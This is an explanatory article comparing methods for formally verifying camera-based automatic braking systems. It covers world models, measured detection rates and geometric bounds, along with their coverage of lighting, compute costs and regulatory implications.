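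In the greyscale benchmark, four random numbers represent everything about the scene except distance. These numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can say what range of lighting they represent, if any. The greyscale proof therefore covers distances and speeds but not lighting.

For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues used a world model, a network that learns to generate what a camera would record. Their model generates each image from the car's distance and speed and the height of the sun. The proof covers every sun height from the horizon to directly overhead, even if the height jumps between frames. This is an advance because it makes explicit which lighting conditions the proof covers, but the proof doesn't cover night, street lamps, rain or fog.

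Since the world model has no other inputs, it always draws the same street and the same obstacle. A distance network trained on this scene could learn to judge the car's position from the buildings and ignore the obstacle. The proof would still succeed, but the car might not brake for an obstacle anywhere else.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for an image generator with no random inputs, because meaningless random numbers force the verifier to consider images that no camera would record. In their braking task, removing these inputs reduced the average uncertainty about the car's safety margin from 1.8 m to 0.5 m. But the generator produces only one image for each state, so the lighting is fixed.

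Their proof also covers a much smaller set of starting states, from 6 to 8 m away at 6 to 6.4 m/s, though it allows for some variation in brake strength. After 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, 56% of that set remained undecided. But Geng and colleagues require the car to finish within 3.5 m of the vehicle ahead, so a system that brakes much too early fails. The larger benchmark has no such requirement, so a system that always braked fully would get a perfect result there even though it would be useless on a road.

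### Measuring perception errors instead

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues measure how often a detector finds the obstacle at each distance, instead of using an image generator. They treat each attempt at detection as a weighted coin toss. They divide the distances into bins and compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. To be 95% confident about 42 bins at once, for example, they need 99.88% confidence in each. They then widen each interval to allow for changes in the rate within the bin, which they estimate from a fitted curve. Software computes the lowest and highest chance of a collision that these intervals allow.

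The method gives a range for the collision probability that holds with a chosen confidence, provided the curve doesn't understate how much the rate changes within a bin. The tests used the CARLA simulator and YOLO11, an openly available object detector. The intervals came from 181,000 images recorded on 500 approaches. In 500 further runs, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s, the car crashed 330 times. The computed range was consistent with this for every bin width tested, whereas an earlier method without confidence intervals was wrong every time.

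This method needs only the detector's outputs, so it works for large networks and for networks whose weights are secret. But Cleaveland and colleagues do not report varying the light or weather, and the obstacle was always a red Toyota Prius. Like the 3/n rule, the guarantee applies only to the conditions they sampled.

Treating each frame as a separate coin toss is a more serious weakness. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians. If each frame were a separate toss, it would miss the same person ten times in a row once in ten billion encounters. If it misses the same people in every frame, this happens once in ten encounters. Real detectors are probably somewhere in between, because successive frames look alike. The Honda Accord that AAA tested seems closer to the second case, since it stopped in time in some night runs and hit the mannequin at full speed in others. If misses tend to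 repeat across frames, the computed collision probability could be much too low.

### Deriving the images from geometry

For simple scenes, geometry can give the range of possible images. If a camera has a focal length of 800 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide appears 80 pixels wide at 18 m and about 65 pixels wide at 22 m. At any distance in between, its width falls within that range.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) develop this idea in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. They divide the scene into objects, work out how each one moves or turns in the image as the state changes, and then compute the lowest and highest value each pixel can take. If real images do change in this way, these bounds are certain to contain them all, which a learned generator can't guarantee.

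Estornell and colleagues applied the method to three standard control tasks (a pole on a cart, a pendulum and a two-link arm), but not to driving. The mathematics has terms for brightness and contrast, but they varied only the positions of objects and kept the light fixed. Adding those terms would cover a uniform dimming of the scene, but not the uneven light of headlamps and street lamps.

| What replaces the camera | What the result guarantees | Light and weather |
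|---|---|---|
| GAN | No crash for any image the GAN can produce | No identifiable range |
| World model with sun height | No crash for any sun height in the range | Sun from horizon to overhead, no night or bad weather |
| World model with one image per state | The car stops in time and close enough to the vehicle ahead | Fixed |
| Measured detection rates | A range for the collision probability, at a chosen confidence | No variation reported |
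| Geometry | Bounds on the system's motion, if the images follow the geometry | Fixed |

### Proofs as evidence of safety

A proof covers cases that no one could test one by one. A run of the greyscale benchmark can last 238 steps, with four new random numbers at each, and the proof holds for every possible sequence of them. But simulation had already given almost the same answer. Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations per cell, which found every crash cell but one, and further simulation found the last. The proof took 1,043 GPU-hours and added certainty, but it revealed no new danger. Proofs should be more useful where failures are too rare to find easily by sampling, but those systems are also harder to verify.

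Network size is one limit on these proofs. In ten GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues could prove 120 cells safe with a distance network of 98,000 weights, but only 10 with one of 1.73 million weights that used attention, the mechanism in transformers. The smaller network was easier to verify but less accurate, with distance estimates off by 38 cm on average, compared with 17 cm for the larger one.

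The number of cells is a bigger problem. A crossing pedestrian adds at least a sideways position and a sideways speed to the state. With 100 levels of each, the grid grows from 10,000 cells to 100 million. The present benchmark takes about ten hours on 100 processors, which is practical, but a grid 10,000 times larger would take too long.

The realism of the generated images is harder to establish. The colour world model's images differ from the simulator's by about 12% of the brightness range, and nobody has compared them with images from a real car's camera. Visual similarity may also be the wrong measure. Geng and colleagues trained two generators for another task, driving an underpowered car up a hill. The one with slightly more accurate pixels led to errors in the controller's commands 13 times as large as those from the other generator.

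A better check would compare the distance estimates from real and generated images of the same scene. Verifiers could then add the difference to the proof as a perception error, like the 2 m in the worked example. If the difference stayed below 2 m on 300 independent real drives, the 3/n rule would imply, with 95% confidence, that it exceeds 2 m on fewer than 1% of such drives. The final claim would be statistical but would apply to real roads under the conditions of those drives.

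Most of these proofs also require the network's weights, which carmakers keep secret. A carmaker could run the proof itself and have a test laboratory check it, but would have to repeat it after every update that changes the network. Regulators could still specify what the proof has to cover. To address the gap in FMVSS 127, for example, they could require a world model that takes street-light brightness as an input and has been checked against real images at many levels between 0.2 and 2,000 lux.
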